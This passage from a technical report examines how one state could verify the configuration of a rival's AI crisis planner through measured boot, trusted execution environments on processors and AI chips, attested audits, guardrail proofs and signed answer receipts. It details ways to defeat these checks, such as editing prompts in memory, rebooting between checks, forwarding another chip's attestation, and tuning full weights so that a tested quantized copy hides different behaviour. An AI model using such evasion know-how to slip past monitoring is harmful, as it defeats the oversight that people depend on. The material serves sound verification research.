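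Some processors can also start a new chain of measurements while the machine is running. An instruction resets a separate group of registers, and the hardware measures a small, signed piece of code before running it. The verifier then has to trust less of the firmware that ran earlier, although firmware that stays active can still be a threat.

### Changes after loading

Even a complete boot record describes files as they were when the machine read them. An engineer with administrator access could later overwrite the system prompt in memory without changing the registers. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running memory out of their guide because including them would greatly widen the problem.

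The easiest improvement is to make the disk image read-only. Linux's dm-verity builds a hash tree over the image, and the kernel checks each block against the tree as it reads it. systemd can measure the root of the tree before it activates the image, so one short hash covers the whole image. If someone later alters a block, the next attempt to read it fails. This also suits the planner's weights, since the server can start without first hashing the full terabyte. dm-verity doesn't protect the copy in memory, so the server should also have no debugging tools and as few administrator accounts as possible.

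Another option is to measure repeatedly. A monitoring program can hash the prompt and weights in memory at intervals and extend a register each time. The interval matters a great deal. Suppose the deploying state uses an altered prompt for one hour in a 30-day month, which has 720 hours. The chance that at least one of 30 checks at random moments falls within that hour is

1 − (1 − 1/720)^30 ≈ 0.04

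or about 4%. Checks every minute would be certain to fall within it. An hour could be all that a state needs in a crisis, so infrequent checks are weak protection. Frequent ones have a weakness too, because software with more privileges than the monitor could show it a clean copy of the memory.

### MITRE's three layers of evidence

The framework by Spina and colleagues combines boot records with repeated checks. It sorts the evidence into three layers:

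| Layer | What it should establish | Main evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The hardware is genuine and its firmware is known | Signed hardware report, boot measurements, firmware versions, proof that debugging is off | At start-up, with a fresh nonce or similar proof of timing |
| Image | The loaded software is the intended software | Container hashes, IMA log, hashes of prompt and filter files, check on the weights | At start-up and when containers start or change |
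| Runtime | Nothing has compromised the software since | Checks on the kernel's memory, new programs, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

If there is a failure in any active layer, the machine immediately stops being trusted, and the framework's suggested response is to cut off its access to decryption keys. Unusual behaviour at run time can trigger an alert instead. It also counts as a failure if reports stop for twice the normal interval (two minutes by default). A verifier can also request an immediate check.

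The software that compares the evidence with the reference values runs inside or next to the protected region and sends out only its verdict. This would suit the deploying state, because details such as the list of running programs stay on the server. But the testing state would then have to trust the software's verdict, so it would want the measurements to include the software's code and rules. Spina and colleagues recommend hashing the rules.

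The runtime checks mostly concern the operating system. They compare the tables that direct calls into the kernel with a known good copy, but some implementations miss hooks that divert kernel functions without changing those tables. Spina and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only data, such as switching on a flag that marks a user as an administrator. The planner's system prompt is also data, so someone could change "must" to "may" in memory without failing any of the standard checks. Detecting this would require an additional check that hashes the prompt and weights in memory. The framework also excludes physical attacks, leaving them to the cloud provider's security staff, who in the planner's case would work for the deploying state.

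### Restarts between two checks

The deploying state could also run different software without altering memory. It could restart the server with that software, use it for a week, and restart the tested planner before the next challenge. The registers would match at the checks before and after that week.

TPM 2.0 quotes include information that exposes such restarts. wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, a programmer's reference page, lists the four fields:

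- resetCount rises each time the TPM goes through a full reset, as it does when the server reboots.
- restartCount tracks lesser interruptions, such as suspending the machine and waking it.
- clock counts milliseconds while the chip has power, and carries on from its earlier value after a reboot.
- safe indicates whether the clock might have gone backwards, for example after a sudden loss of power.

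Suppose the quote of 1 March has a resetCount of 41 and the quote of 1 April has 43. The server has rebooted twice between them, and each reboot cleared the registers, so they hold no record of what the server ran in session 41 after the March quote or in session 42.

If both quotes have 41, the server has not rebooted since March, and its boot registers have only accumulated entries in that time. The verifier can replay the April log and see every program that IMA recorded during the month, even one that ran for five minutes at night. Two matching quotes are therefore much stronger evidence when the server has not rebooted between them.

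Servers restart after patches and power cuts, so a reboot does not necessarily mean cheating. Spina and colleagues treat each reboot as the start of a new session that inherits no trust from the last. The two states could require the planner's server to produce a quote at the start and end of every session, using the hash of the previous quote as the nonce. The deploying state would store these quotes with their logs and hand them over at the next monthly check. A session on other software could not produce a matching quote, and that session's number would be missing from the series. The clock would also show roughly how long the server had power between the last quote of one session and the first of the next. A power cut would prevent the closing quote, and the deploying state would have to explain the gap.

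## Trusted execution environments on processors and AI chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to stop the server's operator from altering the planner in memory after it has loaded, which measured boot cannot do. The processor encrypts the memory in which the measured software runs and keeps the key from the operator. It also blocks or detects attempts to write to that memory from outside the TEE.

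On current servers, the protected region is usually a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

### Launching a confidential virtual machine

The deploying state's own hypervisor starts the planner's virtual machine, so the hardware has to detect tampering with the launch. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how this works on Intel processors. The hypervisor supplies the first pages of memory, which contain the virtual machine's firmware. The TDX Module, a program signed by Intel that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor, hashes each page's address and contents into a launch measurement. Once the hypervisor declares the launch finished, nothing can change that measurement. The firmware then records the kernel and its start-up options in the runtime registers,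 following the extend rule.

AMD gives the job to a small security processor on the same chip. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, set out the rule that it applies to each page:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions)

The final digest depends on both the addresses and the order of the pages. It typically covers the firmware, the kernel and its options, a small start-up disk image and the processor's starting state. A virtual TPM has to record everything that loads later, including the weights. AMD's design gives the virtual machine four privilege levels, and a small trusted module at the highest level can run the virtual TPM where even the planner's own kernel cannot alter it.

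The testing state has to calculate the expected launch measurement from the same files. Asad and colleagues warn that a timestamp inside one program is enough to change the measurement. The two states would therefore need a build process that produces identical files every time.

### Keeping the operator out

An engineer with full control of the host might try to change "must" to "may" in the running planner's system prompt. On an Intel server, every 64-byte block of the planner's private memory has an ownership mark. If the host writes to a block, the memory controller clears its mark, and the TDX Module shuts down the virtual machine the next time the planner reads that block.

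The mark protects against software attacks, but someone with physical access to the memory could set it directly. Intel therefore offers a stronger mode that uses a secret key to calculate a 28-bit check value, which it adds to each block. A random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts (2^28), and each failure would stop the planner. The testing state should require this mode because the deploying state has unrestricted physical access.

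On an AMD server, the engineer might try to swap memory pages instead. The hypervisor chooses the physical page behind each address the planner uses, so it could save an encrypted page before an update and restore it later. AMD's hardware keeps a table of every page's owner and proper address. Whenever the hypervisor assigns a page, the hardware marks it as unaccepted, and the planner's next read of that page triggers an exception. According to Asad and colleagues, the virtual machine should then stop. The protection fails if the virtual machine accepts the replacement page, so experts at the test site should check that the planner's kernel does stop.

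These defences are meant to stop an attacker who controls the software on the host. The security of AMD's design depends on whoever houses the machine not attacking the chip itself, and here the deploying state houses it.

The operator may also have ordinary administrative access. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. The hardware does not prevent this, because the virtual machine itself provides the access. Their system limits the damage by giving secrets only to a measured application and disabling memory dumps. The planner's image could simply omit remote login. In the cloud, the customer writes the image and distrusts the host, but here the deploying state controls both, so the testing state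 has to inspect the image closely for back doors.

### From measurement to certificate chain

When the testing state sends a nonce, an Intel server answers in four steps:

1. A program inside the planner's virtual machine asks the TDX Module for a report and supplies the nonce, which goes into a 64-byte field for user data.
2. The processor adds the version of its own security software and seals the report with a key that works only on that machine.
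3. A quoting enclave, an Intel program in a separate protected region, checks the seal and signs the report. The result is the quote.
4. The verifier follows the certificates from the enclave's key to the server's certification key, and from there to Intel.

AMD's security processor signs the quote itself. It derives its signing key from secrets fused into the chip and from the firmware version, so a firmware update produces a new key. A chain of certificates links that key to AMD's root key through an intermediate AMD key. The testing state should bring its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.

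According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), Intel's service certifies the platform and leaves customers to judge the quote's contents. The planner's verifier should check that the measurements match the reference values, reject old firmware, and confirm that debugging is off.

AMD's quotes can also identify the individual chip. The two states could record the chip's number at the test site or at installation, and the testing state could then check whether later quotes come from the same processor. AMD offers cloud companies an alternative key that hides the chip's number, and a treaty should prohibit its use.

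AMD also lets the owner of a virtual machine sign its expected launch digest in advance. The security processor then will not finish the launch if the actual digest differs, and the quote includes a digest of the signing key. If the two states controlled that key jointly, a quote with that key's digest would show that both had approved the image. The deploying state could still launch an unapproved image without the signature, but the quote would lack the digest.

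### Adding the AI chip

The planner's calculations mostly run on AI chips, which have their own memory and firmware. A confidential virtual machine on the processor cannot protect the weights once they reach an ordinary AI chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how NVIDIA extends this protection to its H100 chip.

Each NVIDIA H100 leaves the factory with a unique secret key. At start-up, the chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation report. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and the verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A chain of five certificates links the signing key to NVIDIA's root.

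The AI chip's attestation report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the model. Evidence about the weights has to come from the processor, where the planner's loader hashes them before sending the same bytes to the AI chip.

The host can watch the connection that carries those bytes, so the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the AI chip agree on a shared secret and derive separate encryption keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The driver encrypts the weights and places them in a shared buffer. The chip reads them, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a part of its memory that the host cannot reach.

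Gu and colleagues found this protection incomplete. Some information about the commands sent to the chip's control processor travelled unencrypted. An attacker on the host could alter this information to reorder, repeat or drop commands, but could not rewrite the commands themselves. When the researchers scanned the chip's control registers from the host, confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. Much of the system is closed, so a rival state's experts would have to take parts of it on trust or persuade NVIDIA to open them.

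### Tying the two reports together

A deploying state may own thousands of genuine AI chips. It could run the planner's virtual machine on server A, obtain a correct chip report from server B, and send that report with the virtual machine's own. Both signatures would be valid, and both reports could contain the right nonce.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) closes this gap by nesting the NVIDIA report in the user-data field of the Intel quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice a hash can stand in for a longer report. With eight AI chips, the planner's virtual machine would collect eight reports, g1 to g8, each containing the nonce n, and calculate

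D = H(n || g1 || g2 || ... || g8)

It would then put D in the user-data field before the processor signs the quote. The verifier receives the quote and the eight chip reports, recalculates D and compares it with the value in the quote. If someone swaps a chip report after the processor has signed, the two values will not match.

The processor signs whatever value the virtual machine puts in the field, so D shows only that the virtual machine held those eight reports. The planner's software must itself ensure that the reports come from the same chips with which it holds encrypted sessions. The launch measurement and later measurements identify that software, and the testing state's experts can read its code at the site to confirm that it rejects reports from any other source. If a chip resets, it loses its session keys, and the virtual machine should check the chip again and produce a new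 joint quote.

In this arrangement, all the evidence depends on the processor. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes, notes that NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a processor that has its own confidential mode. A flaw in the Intel or AMD processor can therefore undermine the evidence about the NVIDIA chip.

### Links between chips, and which chips qualify

A terabyte of weights does not fit on one AI chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. NVIDIA's newer B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so six would hold the weights. A standard server with eight B200s would leave some room for the planner's working data.

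NVIDIA's first confidential-computing software for the previous generation's H100 allowed only one AI chip per virtual machine. Later releases allowed several, but Gu and colleagues report that the direct links between the chips stayed unencrypted to preserve speed. In the planner's case, the deploying state's technicians have access to those links and could read or alter the traffic. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts these links as well.

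As of the end of 2026, Blackwell suits a large planner much better than Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. The whole planner should fit in one server if possible, because confidential mode blocks the usual fast, direct transfers between AI chips in different servers. Schambach and colleagues also list Graphcore's AI processors among the accelerators with TEEs.

Chinese accelerators need a separate assessment, since China could be the deploying state and might insist on its own chips. The testing state would need to see the exact chip and firmware produce a report signed with a key that stays inside the chip, rather than rely on a manufacturer's use of the words "confidential computing". It would also need reference values for the firmware, and encrypted links both to the processor and between chips. Until then, it should treat support for confidential computing on chips such as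 Huawei's Ascend series as unconfirmed rather than absent.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a weaker option for a chip without its own TEE, which is to attach the chip to a protected region on the processor and let only that region use it. According to the paper, this is not fully secure because data travels between the two unencrypted. The arrangement would be poor evidence if a state could open the server and tap the connection.

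### User data, weights and identity

The same paper separates two purposes of confidential inference, the industry's name for running a model inside a TEE. It can protect user data, so that a hospital can send patient records to a model without the cloud company reading them. It can also protect the weights, so that a developer can run a model on someone else's computers without having it stolen. A system can do either or both.

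For the crisis planner, the user data would be commanders' questions and the planner's advice. The deploying state wants to keep both secret, but that doesn't help the testing state verify which model is running. The weights matter more to a match, but the testing state needs to confirm their identity, since a secret model could still be the wrong one. Keeping the weights secret is more useful at the test site, where the rival's experts work close to the machine and the deploying state needs to be confident that they cannot copy the model.

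The feature that helps the testing state most lets the owner of data check that the program receiving it is the real inference system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this feature as optional under user data. The testing state needs to make the same check, although it never sends the planner any data.

Their recommended design would not answer it fully. The protected program is a general-purpose loader that contains no weights, so developers can use it with many models and rarely have to change it. But its launch measurement would stay the same if the deploying state loaded a different planner. For the two states, the loader must also record the salted commitment to the tested configuration and refuse to run any other configuration.

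Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that everyone concerned should be able to read the loader's source code, but that reading it is not enough if one party alone controls the build, because that party could add a hidden function while compiling the code. Their first remedy is a reproducible build, in which each state compiles the agreed source on its own machines and the two states compare the results byte for byte. This takes more work than trusting one state's build, but it removes an easy way to cheat.

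### Releasing the key only to measured software

A quote normally reveals a mismatch after it has occurred. Conditional key release can prevent some mismatches by keeping the weights encrypted on disk until the server proves that it is running approved software.

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for this. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Like the planner's manifest, it identifies the weights, but it also includes a policy listing the measurements of approved software and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian of the key both sign it.

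*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a server gets the key to a model's encrypted weights. The server asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, then replies with evidence from its processor and, where the policy requires it, from its AI chip. The evidence ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and a fresh public key. The broker checks the signatures, certificates and measurements, then encrypts the weights' key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. An impostor that forwards another server's evidence therefore cannot decrypt the key it receives.

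The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the server's logic in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the program released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The accompanying 91 tests all passed, but they use made-up certificate authorities and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. They show that the rules work as written, but not that any hardware enforces them. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. Those runs are more relevant, though none of the machines belonged to a hostile state.

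Key release suits its commercial purpose better than it suits the planner. A developer who sends encrypted weights to a customer can keep the only key. But the state deploying the planner also trained it and presumably has an unencrypted copy, so withholding a key would not stop the state from running the same weights, or altered ones, on another server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss training inside a TEE, so that even the owner never holds readable weights. This would make key release far stronger, but a state would have to agree to it before training the model.

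If the testing state runs the broker, it could keep its rival's planner from starting in a crisis. The Weight Custody Manifest makes this worse, because it requires the server to renew its permission at set intervals and to stop and erase the key if renewal fails. A government is unlikely to accept that for a military system. If the deploying state runs the broker, it can change the policy and release the key to anything.

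A possible compromise is to run the broker in its own TEE on the deploying state's network, with a fixed policy signed by both states. Neither state could then withhold or redirect the key alone, and the broker could log each release for the testing state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the broker may have to keep its keys in encrypted memory. A power cut would erase them, and a backup copy outside the TEE would lack the TEE's protection.

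### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared a server's performance with confidential mode on and off. The server used TDX and had two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. The table gives some of their results. A token is a unit of text that a model reads or writes.

| Model | AI chips | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
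|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 4 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% lower output |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same | About 3% lower output |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, 32 requests at once | 14.4% lower output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | Ten mixes of input and output length | 1.2% lower output (median), 6.5% at worst |
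| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% lower output |
| A dense model with 41 billion parameters | 8 | Training at 16-bit precision | 13% more time per step |

The chips calculate at almost full speed in confidential mode, and the delays come from communication. Each command from the processor to an AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 185 commands for each step of its output:

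185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds per step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The large loss for Qwen3-8B had a related cause. Confidential mode made the processor wait for each result before preparing the next step. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-72B, a software change that moves this wait into the background reduced the overhead on a single chip to below 1%.

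Encrypting the links between AI chips reduces performance more when the chips exchange a lot of data. Reading a prompt causes heavy traffic, so MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its performance when its answers were short and only about 3% when they were long. Better software cannot remove this slowdown, but using fewer chips can reduce it.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software, so they have an interest in reporting little slowdown. But they published the unfavourable results too, and their method of running paired tests on one machine is sound. They measured only speed and assumed the system was secure.

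Performance looked worse on older hardware, where Schambach and colleagues lost between 35% and 63% of throughput running the small model Llama-3.1-8B on one H200 with TDX. The difference between generations is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, because the B200 also lost over a third of its throughput when running a small model on standard software. In Schambach and colleagues' tests, attesting the processor and the AI chip together took about 1.2 seconds. That time leaves out some checks, because their Intel system was pre-production and the verifier did not recognise all of the H200's measurements.

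Even the worst of these losses would hardly matter to a planner that answers a few questions an hour. Loading also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second over one encrypted connection to a B200. At that rate, loading a terabyte would take a little under five minutes, and eight parallel connections could shorten that.

Confidential mode can affect the tested configuration's output as well as its speed. It disables one method of combining results across AI chips, so some software switches to a different routine. This could change the last digits of a calculation and occasionally a word of the planner's advice. The two states should therefore run the original tests with confidential mode on, using the same modified inference engine and number of chips as the planner will use in service.

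## Tying a test result to the running system

A quote from the planner's server identifies the configuration that the server loaded but does not include its test results. Only the manifest that both states signed at the site links the configuration to those results. That may be enough for two governments whose experts watched every test together. But the testing state has good reason to keep its scenarios secret, because a deploying state that knew them could train the planner to pass. Running the test inside a TEE would protect the scenarios, and the hardware could sign a single statement covering the model, the test and the score.

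### An audit in three attested steps

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme of this kind for a company with secret weights and an auditor with secret test questions. Each step runs in a newly started TEE. As in the Weight Custody Manifest's exchange, the hardware attests to both the TEE's software and a new public key, so each side can encrypt its secrets for that TEE alone.

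1. Preparation is optional. The company sends its full model, M, to the TEE, which makes a quantized copy, Mq. Quantizing a model means storing each weight in fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. The TEE returns the copy to the company in encrypted form.

2. For the audit, the company sends Mq to a second TEE, and the auditor sends its code and questions. The TEE runs the audit in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It releases a single score, R.

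3. For inference, a third TEE fetches the earlier attestations from a public log and loads the model only if its hash matches theirs. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an encrypted answer with a new attestation.

| Step | What the attestation ties together | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The TEE's software, the hash of M, the hash of Mq | The weights |
| Audit | The TEE's software, the hash of Mq, the hash of the audit code and questions, the score R | The weights from the auditor, the questions from the company |
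| Inference | The TEE's software, the hash of the model, the prompt, the answer, the score R | The weights from the user, the conversation from the company |

The shared hashes link the attestations, so a user who gets an answer from M can look up the attestation that Mq came from M, and then the one that Mq scored R.

The pseudocode that Schnabl and colleagues published has a gap in the audit step. The hardware signs the hashes of the model and the audit, but the TEE publishes the score separately, so somebody could attach a better score to a genuine attestation. The paper's text describes an attestation that covers all three, which a working system would need. The paper also leaves out protection against replay, which a nonce from the testing state would supply.

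The audit step suits the two states well, but the inference step would need changing. The inference step gives proof to the person who asked the question, who in this case is one of the deploying state's own commanders. The testing state needs that proof but must not see the conversation. The planner's loader could instead accept only a configuration with a signed test result, and include the hash of that result in the server's attestation quotes.

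The two states would also have to agree on how much the audit may release, because secret audit code could copy weights into its output. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place can carry only about 10 bits, so it is nearly useless for theft. But the testing state's experts would surely want to read the planner's answers, not just count the bad ones, and thousands of pages of answers could hide a lot of stolen data. One compromise is to release only the answers that the audit code marks as violations, up to a fixed number of pages.

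### Scores, speed and cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which runs on ordinary processors and could not use an AI chip. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They repeated the tests on three set-ups without a TEE.

| Measure | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | NVIDIA L40S, 16-bit weights |
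|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries on XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

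The paper gives the cost of its audits as 21.7 times that of inference on an AI chip. That ratio actually compares the AI chip with the four-core processor without a TEE ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). For the TEE itself, the table gives

$5.80 ÷ $0.12 ≈ 48

The TEE was also about 110 times slower than the AI chip, an L40S. At these speeds, writing 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens, would take almost three hours in the TEE and about a minute and a half on the L40S.

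Almost all of this penalty comes from running the model on a CPU, which is no longer necessary now that some AI chips have their own TEEs. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran an attested MMLU test of an unquantized Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA H100 with Intel TDX. The test took 7.93 minutes, compared with 7.73 minutes on the same machine without the measurements and attestation. Both runs used confidential mode, so the comparison excludes the overhead of the mode itself, which is often only a few per cent for large models on recent chips.

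### Whether a test of the copy covers the full model

Schnabl and colleagues quantized the model because their TEE had too little memory. They suggest that a company could deploy the full model M and offer the audit of the quantized model Mq as a valid approximation. They argue that the attestation proves that Mq came from M by a known procedure, and that this procedure hardly affects the scores.

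The paper's measurements support the second claim for average scores. In a separate comparison, the 8-bit model scored 57.5% on MMLU and the 4-bit model 56.2%, counting only answers that the scoring program could read. The table's larger gap, between 51.4% and 58.9%, is probably misleading. With unreadable answers excluded, the paper also gives 54.6% for the 16-bit model and 57.4% for the 4-bit model in the TEE, so the like-for-like gap seems to be between 1.5 and just over 3 points.

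Rare failures are harder to compare. The 4-bit model gave 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate between about 1.4% and 4.2%. A test of that size could easily miss it if the full model misbehaved twice as often as its 4-bit copy. Differences in how often the models recommend striking first would be even harder to detect, because those recommendations should be much rarer than toxic replies.

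The argument fails altogether if the developer is trying to deceive. Quantization rounds the weights, so many different models produce the same quantized copy. If the rule rounds to the nearest tenth, for instance, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The deploying state could train a harmless copy first, then adjust the full model's weights to produce the advice it wants, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The TEE would correctly attest that Mq came from M, and Mq would pass every test. How far these adjustments can change a model's behaviour depends on the model and the rounding rule, but a rival should not assume the effect is negligible.

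The solution is to deploy the same copy that was tested. The experts should test the planner at the precision it will run at, whether that is 4 bits or 16. Attested quantization is still useful if the deploying state later moves the planner to a chip that needs another format, because it shows that the new weights were produced from the approved ones by an agreed program and not by further training. In that case, the testing state could reasonably shorten the retest, but not skip it.

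### Proof that a guardrail ran

The deploying state may want to keep parts of its scaffold secret, or change them without a new test. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest only the guardrail, a filter that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs. An open-source wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all the agent's messages and, where relevant, its tool calls. The TEE measures the wrapper at start-up. The wrapper loads the developer's agent only after this measurement, and the TEE does not measure the agent.

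For a user's request x, the wrapper passes the agent's work through the guardrail and produces a response r. The hardware then signs two values:

m = the measurement of the wrapper and guardrail

d = H(x, r)

The user checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the public code, and recalculates d. If everything matches, this guardrail ran when the machine produced this response. The agent's system prompt and other private components stay secret.

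Jin, Duan and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. They modified the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification caught every change. The delays were moderate:

| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter (Llama Guard 3) | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
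| Fact checker (Loki) | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's response in the factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one that could run the agent, mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory.

The paper is unusually frank about what a user should still not trust:

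- The guardrail makes mistakes. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and Loki caught 81% of the false claims.
- The developer may be dishonest. Since the guardrail's code is public, a developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through.
- The wrapper may have a flaw that lets the unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Jin, Duan and colleagues suggest loading only prompts and other material that cannot run as code.
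- Outside services may be unreliable. The wrapper's code shows which services the agent calls, but the user has to decide whether to trust them.

They conclude that nobody should advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

The language model in the experiment, GPT-5.1, was one of these outside services, so the attestation did not cover its weights. Under the same arrangement, the deploying state could replace the planner's model as often as it liked and still prove that its first-strike filter checked every answer. The testing state should not accept this proof in place of a full match, because its experts tested the model and the filter together. If a new model recommended a first strike 100 times, a filter as weak as Llama Guard would let about 46 through.

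Even with a full match, a proof for each answer would be useful because an ordinary quote shows only that the server loaded the filter, not that a particular answer went through it.

### Signed statements about properties

The audit score in Schnabl and colleagues' scheme is an example of property attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about what a model can do or how it was made. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues developed this method in *Laminator* (2024) to make model cards verifiable. Model cards are short documents in which developers describe a model's training, accuracy and limits, and readers normally have to take them on trust.

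Two of Laminator's attestations are enough to connect a test with a later answer:

accuracy attestation = Sign(H(M), H(D), a)

output attestation = Sign(H(M), H(I), H(O))

Here M is the model, D is the test set, a is the accuracy, I is an input and O is the output. Both statements contain H(M), so together they show that the model that scored a on D also produced O from I. For the planner, a could instead be the number of scenarios in which it recommended a first strike.

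The hardware signs whatever the program inside the TEE reports, so the deploying state could write a program that reports a perfect score without running any test. Laminator's verifier therefore keeps a list of approved programs and the properties each may attest. The test set needs approval too, because a high score on easy questions means little. Duddu and colleagues leave that approval to an outside certifier. In the planner's case, the testing state would sign the hash of its own scenarios.

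Laminator ran on CPUs and handled small models, the largest with under 15 million parameters. Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the method to large language models, with attestations for fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and whole chat sessions. The session attestation includes a hash of the conversation so far, which matters because a planner's later answers in a crisis depend partly on the earlier ones.

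They also had to deal with test sets too large for the TEE's memory, which stay on an ordinary disk where the server's operator can alter them. PAL\*M hashes each record as it arrives, together with its position number, and turns the result into a number. It multiplies these numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime q:

fingerprint = h(r1) × h(r2) × ... × h(rn) mod q

The software may read the records in random order, but the order doesn't affect the fingerprint, which is the product of the records' hashes modulo a prime. With a toy prime of 11 and hashes of 3, 5 and 7, the fingerprint is 105 mod 11 = 6. The position numbers stop the operator from answering a request for record 12 with record 7. With a real 2,048-bit prime, each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, so 3,000 crisis scenarios would add less than eight seconds to a test.

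Hashing the weights takes longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it added about 27 seconds to a short job that otherwise took 14.5 seconds. It added 28 seconds to a 50-question session that otherwise took 227 seconds, because the system hashed the weights only once. This is another reason to hash the planner's weights only when they are loaded.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program for finding flaws in security protocols. They confirmed that an attacker who controls the host's software cannot forge a result undetected. They assumed that the chips are sound and excluded physical attacks, such as swapping one AI chip for another.

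### Receipts for single answers

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for recording a single answer. It is one engineer's draft for the IETF, not a standard, and it expired on 2 September 2026 unless it was renewed. After each answer, the software in the TEE signs a receipt containing hashes of the weights, the request, the response and the TEE's attestation document. The receipt also includes a timestamp, a counter that rises with each receipt, and optionally a nonce. Hashing and signing take about 37 microseconds on an ordinary cloud server, so even a busy planner could issue a receipt for every answer.

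Receipts would be most useful in a dispute. If the testing state suspected that the planner had recommended a strike on a particular night, the deploying state could show an inspector that night's prompt and answer. The inspector would hash them and compare the hashes with the receipt. A gap in the receipt numbers would show that a receipt was missing. The numbering starts again whenever the software restarts, so the inspector would also need the TPM's count of reboots.

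The draft leaves several things for the two states to settle. Its model hash covers the weights but not the system prompt or the filter. On Intel servers, the receipt copies the launch measurement and two of the four runtime registers, so a prompt recorded in either of the other two registers would not appear in the receipt. The verifier would also have to get and check the full attestation document.

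The draft also does not define how the signing key relates to the TEE. Tsyrulnikov recommends creating the key inside the TEE and including its public half in the attestation document. The treaty should make this compulsory, because otherwise the deploying state could sign receipts outside the TEE, for example on a laptop.

Old receipts can become unreliable too. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) limits claims about an attested configuration to cases where the attestation infrastructure remains intact. Anyone who later extracted a signing key could produce backdated receipts. If the testing state regularly collected one hash of all receipts so far, a forger could not add receipts to the periods already covered.

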